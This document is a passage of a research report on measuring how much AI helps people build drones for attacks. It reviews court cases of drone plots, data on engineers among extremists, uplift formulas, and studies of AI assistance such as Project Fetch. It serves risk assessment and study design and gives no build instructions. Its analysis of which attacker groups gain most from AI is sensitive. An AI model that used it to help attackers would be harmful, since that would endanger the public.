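A small set of recent plots gives a rough idea. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, reviews cases involving lone plotters and small cells, most of them since 2023. Eight of the plots or arrests involve drones in some way. Sorting them by the type of drone gives this result:

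| Type of drone | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ready-made, as far as anyone has reported | 4 (India, Indonesia, Kuwait, Michigan) |
| Built by the suspect | 2 (Coventry, Tennessee) |
| Planned but apparently not built | 1 (Antwerp) |
| Only written material found | 1 (Türkiye) |

Dass chose these cases to illustrate a trend, so the proportions are not an estimate for all plots. But the cases do show that even people acting without a large organisation often skip building a drone.

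The availability of ready-made drones weakens the link between uplift on a building task and danger to the public. Without AI, an attacker who can't build a drone may buy one instead of giving up, and many ready-made drones can fly a set route. If a model raises the share of people who can build a drone from 20% to 45%, the share who can obtain one therefore rises by less than 25 percentage points. Building matters most when a ready-made drone won't do what the attacker wants, and public records rarely show how often that happens.

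### Lone builders and small cells

Court cases give much more detail about individuals. The clearest example of a builder with engineering training is Mohamad Al Bared, a 27-year-old doctoral student from Coventry. A jury in Birmingham convicted him in September 2023, and a judge gave him a life sentence with a minimum of 20 years (Guernsey Press, *PhD student who designed and built drone for IS jailed*, 2023). He had a degree in mechanical and chemical engineering and specialised in laser drilling (UAS Vision, *PhD Student Jailed for Life for Building IS Kamikaze Drone*). He had been in contact with Islamic State online, though he denied supporting it.

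Al Bared began building his drone in July 2022, and police seized it when they raided his home on 31 January 2023, according to The Coventry Observer's *Coventry PhD student jailed after building drone to give to ISIS* (2023). He had six or seven months to produce the prototype, which he never used in an attack. He started about four months before ChatGPT came out, so his case shows that a well-trained person could get this far without today's models.

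Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to attack buildings in Washington with remote-controlled aircraft, had studied physics, not engineering. The Huntington News' *NU grad sentenced on charges related to terror plot* reports that he graduated from Northeastern University in Boston in 2008 and began planning the attack in 2010. For much of 2011, he worked with undercover FBI agents who he thought were al-Qaeda recruiters. The FBI arrested him that September. He pleaded guilty the next year, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ashland Man Who Plotted Attack on Pentagon And U.S. Capitol Pleads Guilty* (2012), and received 17 years in prison. The aircraft were model planes, so his case shows little about whether he could have built a drone that flew itself. The agents' involvement also makes it hard to tell how far he would have got alone.

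Skyler Philippi, a white supremacist in Tennessee, built a drone and test-flew it, according to court documents that Nashville Scene reported. He had supposed helpers who were working for the government. Federal agents arrested him in November 2024, just before he could attack an electrical substation with inert devices that informants had given him. He pleaded guilty in September 2025. It isn't clear what education or trade he had, or how long he took to build the drone.

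In October 2025, Belgian police arrested three people in Antwerp, aged 18, 23 and 24, over an alleged plot against the prime minister. Prosecutors said there were signs that the suspects intended to build a drone, according to Observador's *Bélgica. Detidos três jovens suspeitos de planear "ataque jihadista" contra primeiro-ministro* (2025). Apparently, they had not yet built one. The authorities released one of the three because there wasn't enough evidence to hold him. Dass reports that the 23-year-old was studying cybersecurity and the 18-year-old defence and security.

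Of the four people here whose field of study is public, only Al Bared was an engineer. If these four were a random sample of lone drone plotters, that result would be consistent with engineers making up anywhere from under 1% to about 81% of all such plotters. They aren't a random sample, and two of them are suspects in the same plot, so the uncertainty is even larger.

The cases are more useful for setting entry rules. Al Bared and Ferdaus had both finished a degree before they started. The Amazon and Nemesys rule for chemistry allows participants no more than an unfinished degree in a relevant subject. A drone study with the same rule would have excluded Al Bared and perhaps Ferdaus. Researchers who use students as a proxy for people like them should include postgraduates and recent graduates, and ask for practical experience as well as courses. Al Bared's speciality in laser drilling is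 little evidence of what he knew about autopilots.

### Engineers among violent extremists

There is more evidence about violent extremists in general. For *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) compiled a list of 404 members of violent groups in the Muslim world. They found that engineers were three to four times as common among violent Islamists as one would expect from engineering students' share of university students in Islamic countries. Their later book, *Engineers of Jihad*, covers 497 people from Muslim countries and 344 born or raised in the West, according to a review by Cherif (2016).

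The pattern also appears in smaller groups. According to Hot Air's *Does engineering education breed terrorists?* (2016), 27 of 40 jihadists who had studied abroad were engineers (68%), as were 32 of 71 extremists who were born or grew up in Western countries (45%). By comparison, 16.2% of students in general choose engineering, according to IMechE, Britain's professional body for mechanical engineers. *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, gives a much larger figure, 14 times what chance would predict. It probably compares extremists with the whole population, including people who never went to university. For a cohort of students, the comparison with other students is more relevant.

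Gambetta and Hertog argue that two factors together best explain why engineers are overrepresented in some violent groups. One is relative deprivation, meaning that engineers in the Islamic world found their prospects far worse than their education had led them to expect. The other is a mindset that includes a preference for order and a dislike of ambiguity, which they think is more common among engineers and draws people to certain radical movements. They reject the more obvious explanation that violent groups recruit engineers to make things.

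Gambetta and Hertog's comparison with other movements gives some support to the second factor. Their working paper *Engineers of Jihad* found almost no engineers among violent left-wing extremists. If groups simply wanted technical skills, left-wing groups should have wanted them too. The evidence on the far right is less consistent. The working paper found engineers there but not in unusual numbers, while Hot Air's account of the later book describes disproportionate numbers in some neo-Nazi and white-supremacist groups.

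There are reasonable objections to both the data and the explanation. An interviewer for the political science website Good Authority asked whether engineers might simply recruit their friends. If they do, ten engineers from one group of friends count as ten pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. This would make the figures less precise, but a single group of friends couldn't explain a similar pattern among people raised in the Middle East and in Europe.

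Another problem is that researchers can classify only people whose education was recorded. Leaders and notorious attackers get more attention than ordinary members and may be better educated, which would exaggerate the share of graduates. It would exaggerate the share of engineers among graduates only if engineers were more likely to become well known than other graduates, such as doctors and lawyers.

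The mindset explanation is the weakest part. Researchers can't test the personalities of people who died decades ago, so they infer each person's outlook from the subject of their degree. People with a certain outlook may choose engineering, studying it may change their outlook, or something else may explain both the outlook and the choice of degree. The finding that engineers are over-represented can be right even if this explanation is wrong.

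The finding moderately supports including engineering students in a drone study. But Gambetta and Hertog counted extremists, most of whom had no connection with drones. If groups don't recruit engineers for their skills, an engineer in a group may not be the one who builds its drones.

The invented uplifts show how much the finding could change an estimate. Suppose everyone in the target population resembles either an engineering student, with an uplift of 25 points, or a novice, with an uplift of 6. If 16.2% are engineers, the average uplift is 9.1 points. If 45% are engineers, it is 14.6 points, which is 60% higher. Applying the share among extremists to drone builders without evidence could therefore produce a substantial error.

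The finding is no reason to suspect students who volunteer. If one student in a million became a violent extremist, and engineering students were four times as likely to, 999,996 of every million engineering students still would not.

### Why known cases may not be typical

Researchers know mainly about people whom the police caught and groups that carried out or claimed an attack. Someone who buys a motor, fails to make it spin and gives up will probably never appear in a record. Suppose 100 untrained people and 20 trained people try to build a drone for an attack, and the authorities discover 5% of the untrained and 50% of the trained, because most untrained people give up early. The records would contain five untrained people and ten trained ones, so trained people would account for two-thirds of the known cases although they made only a sixth of the attempts.

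The bias could also run the other way, because skilled builders may hide their work better or not need accomplices. Ferdaus and Philippi both dealt with people secretly working for the government, and someone who can do everything alone is less likely to meet an informant. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

Counts of attacks are also incomplete. Haugstvedt included only incidents with details he could verify, such as the date, place and target. He counted 22 attacks in Mexico over the whole period, far fewer than official statements there reported. Solace Global cites Mexican media reports that the authorities were dismantling up to eight armed drones a day in one state. Haugstvedt's count is more reliable for each incident but may miss most attacks by criminal groups.

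Most of this evidence is also dated. Chávez and Swed's comparison of 998 groups stops in 2019, and Haugstvedt's count stops in 2023. Some of the extremists in Gambetta and Hertog's book were born in the 1930s or soon after. These sources describe people who had to rely on their own training, on one another or on written instructions.

AI could lead more people with little training to try to build drones for attacks, because they might ask a model for help that once required a skilled accomplice. This would also remove some of the contacts through which informants find plotters. A researcher quoted by Dutch Caribbean News says some armed groups already use offline AI tools to produce training material.

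AI could also change who gets caught. Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen For Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026) reports that Pakistani investigators arrested a 17-year-old student in Lahore in November 2026 over an alleged plan to bomb a college. The FBI and, it seems, Anthropic had given them information about his conversations with Claude. They found no explosives and hadn't established whether the plan went beyond talk. The case didn't involve a drone, but it shows how the use of online chatbots may expose inexperienced people's plans at a very early stage. Records from the next few years may therefore contain more novices even if no more novices are trying. People who use offline models won't be detected this way.

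### Weighting uplift by attempts

A simple formula combines the uplift for each cohort with the number of people who try. For a cohort $k$, let $A_k$ be the number of people who attempt to build a drone for an attack and $U_k$ the uplift, written as a fraction. If AI doesn't change the number of attempts, then

$$\text{added successes} = \sum_k A_k \times U_k.$$

The table applies this to the invented uplifts from the harmless task, first with 100 attempts by novices and then with 30, which are also invented numbers.

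| Cohort | Uplift | Attempts | Added successes | Attempts with fewer novices | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | 6 points | 100 | 6 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Engineering students | 25 points | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | 20 points | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Professional robotics engineers | 2 points | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 142 | 15.04 | 72 | 10.84 |

Novices have one of the smallest uplifts, but they produce the most added successes if there are 100 of them and rank third, behind students and hobbyists, if there are 30. Each cohort's uplift is the same in both cases, so researchers couldn't learn which ranking is right even from a perfect trial.

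The average uplift is higher with 30 novices (about 15.1 points per attempt) than with 100 (about 10.6 points), even though AI adds fewer successes in total with 30. A team that reports only the average could make a smaller problem look larger.

Nobody knows how many novices try, so it is more honest to report how many it would take to change the ranking. If 20 students produce 5 added successes and each novice produces 0.06 on average, novices produce more than students only when more than about 83 of them try for every 20 students. They overtake hobbyists at about 67. Readers who think novices rarely try can then see which cohort matters most on that assumption.

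The formula also treats every success as equally harmful. In this example, the two cohorts would contribute equally only if one professional's success did as much damage as 125 successes by students. That ratio seems extreme for a person working alone, but less so for an engineer whose software a large group copies.

If AI changes the number of attempts, the calculation needs another term. Write $A_k$ for the attempts without AI, $B_k$ for the attempts with it, and $p_k$ for the success rate with AI. Then

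$$\text{added successes} = \sum_k \left[A_k U_k + (B_k - A_k)\,p_k\right].$$

Suppose that AI raises the number of novices who try from 30 to 100, and that 8% of those who try with AI succeed. The original 30 still add 1.8 successes, as before. The 70 new people add another 5.6, because none of them would have tried without AI. The total is 7.4, again the most of any group. An uplift study would miss most of this effect, since everyone in both arms has already agreed to try.

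## Whether AI helps weaker or stronger builders more

To estimate how many successes AI would add, a study team needs to replace the invented uplift for each cohort with a real one. Two plausible views about which cohort gains most lead to opposite rankings.

On the levelling view, AI helps weaker builders more because it supplies what they lack. A novice who doesn't know how to read a camera feed in code can ask a model, while an engineer learns little from the answer. On the multiplying view, AI helps skilled builders most because they ask for the right thing, notice wrong answers and fix the model's mistakes, whereas people who can't check the code have to trust it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99, found that experienced developers plan the work and supervise AI agents closely.

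### Points, ratios and odds ratios

Both views can be right about the same results, because the ranking depends on how researchers measure the gain. Besides subtracting or dividing the success rates, they can compare the odds of success, which are the successes divided by the failures. If $p_0$ is the success rate without AI and $p_1$ the rate with it, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

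The table applies several measures to the invented results for the harmless task.

| Cohort (invented results) | Success without and with AI | Points | Ratio | Odds ratio | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | 2%, 8% | 6 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6% |
| Engineering students | 20%, 45% | 25 | 2.25 | 3.3 | 31% |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | 40%, 60% | 20 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 33% |
| Professional robotics engineers | 95%, 97% | 2 | 1.02 | 1.7 | 40% |

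In this table, students gain most in percentage points, novices gain most by the ratio and the odds ratio, and professionals gain most by the share of failures that AI removes. Someone could therefore accurately report either that AI helps beginners most or that it helps experts most.

Measuring gains in percentage points also makes AI look more helpful to people whose success rate starts near 50%. Suppose AI multiplied everyone's odds of success by 2.25. Hobbyists would still go from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 points, but novices would gain only 2.4 points and professionals 2.7. A study could therefore find that hobbyists gain far more than the other two cohorts even though the model had the same effect on everyone's odds.

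Percentage points are still the right measure for estimating harm, but the odds ratio is more useful for judging whether a model gives similar help to people who start at different levels. An odds ratio is easy to confuse with a ratio of success rates, and the two can differ a lot. For hobbyists, an odds ratio of 2.25 means that only 1.5 times as many succeed.

Ratios and odds ratios are also unstable when success rates are close to zero. If one of 50 novices succeeds without AI and four of 50 succeed with it, the ratio is 4, but one more success without AI would cut it to 2. A study should report both success rates for every cohort, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

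### Customer-support agents and students

Much of the early support for the levelling view came from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,179 customer support agents, whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) reports that productivity rose by 14%. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that newer and less skilled agents benefited most and the most skilled benefited little. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones.

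Copying the best agents makes sense when many customers have nearly the same problem. It may work less well for a home-built drone with a fault that nobody has described before.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a proposed solution. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so even the best were fairly new. The researchers divided them into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

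| Agents, by earlier ratings | Change in time to identify the problem | Change in customer rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | −0.28 |

The weakest agents' ratings improved most and the strongest agents' ratings fell, while the middle fifth gained the most speed. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines, because those who used it spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly. The best agents also used it least, in about 18% of chats compared with 39% for the weakest.

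The differences in ratings may be exaggerated. Some agents land in the lowest fifth after an unlucky month and would recover anyway, while some land in the highest fifth after a lucky one and would fall back. Ni and colleagues say they compared each fifth of the AI arm with the same fifth of the control arm, which would remove this problem. But if we count the effect in the fourth fifth as zero, the five effects average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall effect of 0.04. That could happen if the weakest agents contributed less data, or if some of the luck remained in the estimates. The finding that weaker agents benefited more seems more reliable than the size of the gap.

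Prior knowledge made no clear difference to how much AI helped students in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, a May 2026 paper by Anand and Idan. They asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to study language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. Those with ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final exam, and the others averaged 48%.

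Skill in prompting ChatGPT and checking its answers predicted who would gain more from it, but grades and scores on an earlier exam did not. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than better-prepared students only if they had that skill.

This is weak evidence that AI helps people more when they know less about the subject, and more when they are better at using AI. A difference between two uplifts is harder to detect than an uplift itself, so a study of this size could easily miss an effect of prior knowledge. It's also unclear how Anand and Idan measured skill with AI, because they list it among the students' self-ratings but then write that students didn't rate themselves on it. The subject was language models, so students who were good at using them may already have known some of the material.

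The study also tested whether a roadmap of topics would narrow the gap. Beginners who got the roadmap along with ChatGPT scored 45%, compared with 38% for those with ChatGPT alone, and those with little AI skill seemed to benefit most. Neither result was statistically significant. If the pattern holds for drones, giving the AI arm a list of build stages would help its weaker AI users and make the measured uplift depend less on AI literacy.

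### Programmers with newer tools

Early coding assistants, which mostly suggested the next few lines, also helped less experienced developers more. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that in field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks with AI, and the less experienced gained most. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the tool, so some of their larger gain may come from using it more. METR's trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, also fits the pattern of AI helping experienced developers less.

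AI agents may favour experience instead. An agent does many steps by itself, so the user must describe a larger piece of work and judge a larger result. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers using the code editor Cursor. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports his finding that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code about 6% more often, whereas less experienced workers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. Cursor, the company that sells the editor, adds that experienced developers wrote more plans before coding.

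A high acceptance rate could mean that someone gives good instructions or that they don't check the result. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted code contributions made with agents. Peripheral developers, who are less involved in a project, tended to merge the code even when verification was incomplete. A drone builder who skipped the same checks might lose the aircraft, while on a website the result might be a bug report.

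The largest dataset comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Among apparent novices, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% among users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

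A background in software mattered much less. People in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. That is encouraging for hobbyists who know how a drone should behave but can't program, since an agent could write the code while they judge how the drone flies.

These figures can't show which cohort gains more from AI, because there was no control arm. In the invented results, professionals have the highest success rate with AI (97%) but the smallest uplift. Claude also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

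### Project Fetch

*Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, tested people with little robotics skill but a lot of practice with AI. In August 2025, Anthropic recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers. None was a robotics expert, although a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions at school. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team without it.

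The teams had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. They began with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the dog's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and write a program to steer the dog. Finally, the dog had to find and fetch the ball without human control.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself, though the team with Claude came close. Its dog could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back.

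Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog. There were several ways to connect, and some of the online information about them was wrong. The control team believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method. After watching them struggle for a long time, the organisers gave them a hint. Without the hint, they might have completed fewer tasks, so the results probably understate how much Claude helped that day.

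The control team was faster at writing the program to steer the dog and at tracking the dog's position. The steering comparison is a little unfair, because the Claude team's program showed live video and was much easier to use. The Claude team nearly had a solution for position tracking, but its coordinates were flipped, and the team spent time on another approach before fixing them. The Claude team also wrote about nine times as much code as the control team, and some of that code was a distraction.

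The team with Claude also set its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Claude had written much of the control program, but the humans still had to choose a safe distance.

All eight participants used Claude every day at work. Anthropic expects that the gap between the teams with and without Claude would be smaller among people less familiar with AI, because those given Claude would need time to learn to use it and those without it would be less disoriented by losing it. Some members of the team without Claude felt their coding skills had become less sharp.

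Project Fetch is good evidence that AI can help programmers use unfamiliar hardware, although its two teams provide only two independent results. It can't show whether AI helps weaker or stronger builders more, because its participants included no robotics experts and nobody new to programming or AI.

### Claude without a team

Less than a year later, the same tasks needed hardly any human help. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, by itself. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, entered the first instruction, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task. The team ran three trials and left out the tasks that involved a physical controller.

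| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks both teams had finished | Lines of code written in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team that used the older model, but it couldn't make the dog push the ball back with enough control. People could do this by hand with some practice, because they saw the ball drift and corrected the dog's next movement. Only the researcher with more robotics experience got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously, and Ilie and colleagues don't say how long that took or whether Claude helped. They think it very likely that current models could do the same with more time and software support.

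The change in models also affects which human baseline researchers should use. For Project Pilot, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, to see whether models could make a drone find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs divided the work into five sub-tasks. Its staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, used coding agents to write a reference program for each. Anthropic argues that a baseline set by people without AI no longer reflects how most software engineers work.

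The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the reference programs on four of the five sub-tasks in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on average it did so on only three. It did worst at turning video into a map of the office. On a real flight, it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

The Project Pilot baseline shows whether a model working alone can match AI experts who have access to AI. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody attempted the sub-tasks without AI. Full-time roboticists might also have set a higher baseline.

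### Where prior skill still matters

If a model can do the software by itself, prior programming skill may no longer matter for that part of the build. Suppose the model completes the software with probability $c$ whoever is using it, and members of cohort $k$ complete it unaided with probability $s_k$. The uplift on the software is $c - s_k$, so the people least able to complete it unaided gain most, which is the purest form of the levelling view.

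The result changes when people have to build the drone first. If a share $h_k$ of the cohort finishes the hands-on work, and AI doesn't help with it, then

$$\text{uplift on the whole build} = h_k \times (c - s_k).$$

Take the earlier invented figures for novices and hobbyists, and suppose the model completes the software 95% of the time.

| Cohort (invented figures) | Finish the hands-on work | Finish the software without AI | Uplift on the software | Uplift on the whole build |
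|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | 10% | 20% | 75 points | 7.5 points |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | 80% | 50% | 45 points | 36 points |

AI now makes the two cohorts equally good at software, but it still raises hobbyists' scores on the whole build by almost five times as many points as the other cohort's. Hands-on skill becomes more valuable as models improve only at software.

If AI also raised the share of novices who finish the hands-on work from 10% to 40%, their overall success rate would rise from 2% to 38%. This 36-point gain would match the hobbyists', assuming AI doesn't also improve the hobbyists' hands-on work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives little reason to expect such a large improvement from mid-2025 models, but nobody has measured how much current models help novices with soldering and wiring.

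Following AI instructions about a physical machine may take skill. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people tried to help robots recover from failures by following requests written by language models. Experts succeeded in 207 of 280 trials (74%) and novices in 161 of 280 (58%). The experiment had no comparable group without AI-written requests, so the gap between experts and novices might have been larger without them.

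Experienced roboticists don't automatically gain from AI either. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) studied four professionals who program industrial robots. On two days eight weeks apart, each engineer did six kinds of task, each kind once with an AI agent and once without. The agent didn't make them faster or improve how well their programs worked, except when they had to produce a lot of nearly identical code. The engineers missed being able to see the robot's movements, which they normally check in a simulator.

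Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots in that study, as it did among Anand and Idan's students. Four engineers are too few to establish this. They also used an open-weight model that ran on the company's own server, so the results may understate what the leading models can do. Their work with the agent improved by the second day, but the researchers had changed the agent's set-up in between, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

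Programming skill may matter again when something goes wrong. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents helped people finish an initial task but left them with a weaker understanding of their code, and didn't prepare them to extend it without an agent. After a crash, a drone builder who still has the model can ask it to fix the code, but has to describe what the drone did. The cause may be a loose propeller, which the model can't see but a hobbyist would probably check first.

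Researchers could test how much prior skill still contributes by adding a condition in which the model works alone on a finished drone. As in the second phase of Project Fetch, a staff member would connect the drone, enter the task and approve commands without giving advice. The team could repeat this many times without recruiting anyone and compare the model's success rate with those of novices and hobbyists using the same model on identical drones. If all three rates were similar, prior skill would add little to the software work, and the team could spend more of its budget studying assembly and repair. If hobbyists did better than the model alone and novices did worse, skill would still matter, and some novices might succeed more often if they let the model work alone.

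## How to measure skill before the study

A comparison between novices and hobbyists needs good evidence that the two groups differ in skill, and the group labels alone are weak evidence. Researchers can learn more by asking participants about their experience, testing their knowledge, or watching them do a short sample of the work.

Asking people about their skill takes minutes and costs almost nothing. A knowledge test takes longer to write but is quick to mark. A work sample, such as soldering a joint or flying a short course, needs equipment and somebody to score it, but comes closest to the skill itself. Researchers should check that whichever method they use predicts how well people perform. The usual check is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict who does better, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

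### How well self-ratings match performance

The best evidence on measuring skill comes from programming. In *Measuring Programming Experience*, Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues compared what 128 students at three German universities said about their experience with how well they understood code. The students filled in a questionnaire, then had 40 minutes for ten tasks, mostly working out what a short program would print. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, Peitek, Bergum and colleagues later gave a similar one-hour test to 37 programmers, from university beginners to a person with 30 years in industry, and measured their correct answers per minute.

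| What people reported | Correlation among 128 students (Feigenspan and colleagues) | Correlation among 37 programmers (Peitek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall experience, from 1 to 10 | 0.54 | Not reported |
| Skill compared with classmates or peers | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Skill compared with a veteran programmer | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Number of programming languages | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Years of programming | 0.36 | 0.15 |
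| Years of professional programming | 0.00 | 0.14 |

In both studies, people's opinions of their own skill predicted performance better than their years of experience did, though years are the most common measure. Feigenspan and colleagues reviewed 161 papers on programming experiments and found that 47 used years, while 84 either didn't explain how they measured experience or didn't mention it.

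Years of experience may have been a poor predictor among the students because they were all at a similar stage and few had worked professionally. Peitek and colleagues had a much more varied group, and years of experience still predicted little. But with only 37 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45 for years of experience and as low as 0.3 for comparison with peers. They also collected 49 measures of experience, so the strongest correlations are probably overestimates. Comparison with peers is more credible than the other measures because it had already predicted well among the students.

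Even the best self-rating from the student experiment accounts for only about 29% of the variation in scores (0.54 squared). Applicants to a paid study that accepts only novices also have a reason to lie about their skill, unlike the students and programmers, whose reward didn't depend on their answers.

More fundamentally, people rate themselves against the people they know. A hobbyist who answers "about average" may be thinking of a racing club, while a student who gives the same answer may be thinking of classmates who have never soldered. Self-ratings are therefore more useful for ranking people within a cohort than for comparing cohorts.

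Self-reports are also somewhat useful for predicting piloting skill. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), people's experience with drones, joysticks and video games all helped predict how accurately they could land a drone without assistance. The researchers combined the answers into a proficiency score that closely tracked landing accuracy. However, they appear to have fitted the score to the same landings, so some of that agreement comes from the fitting. The result is still a good reason to ask novices about video games.

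### Knowledge tests and practical skill

A knowledge test doesn't show whether someone can fly a drone. Commercial drone pilots in the United States have to pass a multiple-choice test on subjects such as weather and airspace. The National Academies' *UAS Flight Proficiency Examination* (2026), a guide for state transport departments, notes that this test doesn't assess flying. In *Quantifying a Scoring Limitation of a Federal UAS Flight Proficiency Exam*, Burgett and Dees (2023) recruited 24 people who had passed the test and found that several lacked basic flight skills.

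A knowledge test makes more sense for tasks that depend mostly on knowledge, such as choosing autopilot settings. For soldering and piloting, a work sample is worth the extra effort.

### Electronics and assembly

A timed soldering exercise can measure most of this skill. Participants might have ten minutes to solder a few wires to a practice board that lights a lamp, and then look for a fault in a second board. The second task matters because some people can solder neatly but can't work out why a circuit has failed. Staff can record whether the lamp lights, how many joints survive a gentle pull, and whether the participant finds the fault.

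The materials are cheap, but the exercise needs soldering irons, ventilation and a supervisor, especially for people who have never soldered. It doesn't test mechanical work, such as fitting motors, or the patience needed for a build that takes weeks. Because the exercise is home-made, researchers also need to validate it by showing that its scores predict success at assembling a drone. At a minimum, two people should grade the same boards separately to see whether they agree.

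### Piloting

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, has a ready-made test of piloting skill. Its *Standard Test Methods for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) describes the basic version. Three wooden stands, ten feet apart, hold five buckets each, and every bucket has a green ring inside. The pilot flies the drone to a series of positions and photographs the buckets from each one. A ring is fully visible only when the drone lines up with its bucket. Pilots have ten minutes to earn up to 40 points, some of them for landing inside a small circle.

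The stands are made of timber, screws, buckets and printed stickers, so the main costs are a supervisor and somewhere to fly. The National Academies guide gives a minimum area of 100 by 40 feet and recommends light wind. According to NIST's *Pocket Guide for Aerial Drones* (2023), the smallest version fits on an indoor basketball court.

The basic test is too easy to separate good pilots from very good ones. Burgett and Dees deliberately recruited mostly inexperienced pilots, yet those who flew in person averaged 38.7 points out of 40. Even the lowest score, 33, was above the 32 required for the main American certificate. The National Academies guide treats a score of 80% as roughly equivalent to a learner's permit. It recommends at least 20 hours of flying for basic missions and 40 for advanced ones.

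A scoring flaw explains part of this. The ring is also visible from much too far away if the drone is at the right angle. When Burgett and Dees disallowed pictures taken more than three feet out of position, the in-person average fell by 4.4 points, or 11% of the maximum, to 34.3, and the lowest score fell to 23. They call the flaw relatively minor because the overall average fell by only 1.8 points, but that figure includes attempts on a flight simulator, where the average fell by 0.5. The averages in the paper imply that only about a dozen of the scored attempts were in person, so none of these figures is precise.

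The simulator may be the better choice for a study. It needs no field, scores each flight automatically and applies the three-foot rule. Scores on it ranged from 19 to 40, which makes it easier to tell people apart. Burgett and Dees report finding no statistical difference between simulator and in-person scores in earlier work, but in this experiment the simulator average was 3.4 points lower before they applied the rule.

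Researchers can also make the test harder. NIST's *Open Test Lane and Related Scenarios Checkride Scoresheet* covers a longer version with five tests of about five minutes each, and the pocket guide includes a setting in which pilots turn their backs and rely on the screen. Difficulty helped to separate pilots in *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots* (2022), where people with at least 15 hours of flying did about equally well on every course but novices did worse on a slalom.

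NIST leaves the choice of pass mark to whoever runs the test. Its pocket guide suggests 40%, 60% or 80% of an expert's score. *A Data Driven Flight Proficiency Benchmark for SUAS Systems Curriculum* offers benchmarks for American community colleges, based on how selected pilots performed. A drone study could likewise base its benchmarks on how its own reference group of engineers or hobbyists performs.

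Even a harder version of the NIST test would miss much of what FPV hobbyists can do. Most camera drones hover by themselves when the pilot lets go of the controls. FPV racers control thrust and rotation directly, a skill that often takes years to learn, according to *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021). A hobbyist with that skill might score no higher on the test than someone who films weddings with a camera drone.

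### Autopilot set-up and programming

A short quiz can test autopilot knowledge. One question might show a planned route on a map and ask what the drone would do if it lost its radio signal. Another might describe a drone that drifts while hovering and ask which sensor to check first. An expert could write ten such questions in a day or two, and a computer can mark them. The questions shouldn't depend on knowing one program's menus, because a hobbyist may know a different program well. A quiz can't show whether somebody can get the software to work on a real aircraft, so before using it, researchers should check that experienced builders score well above novices.

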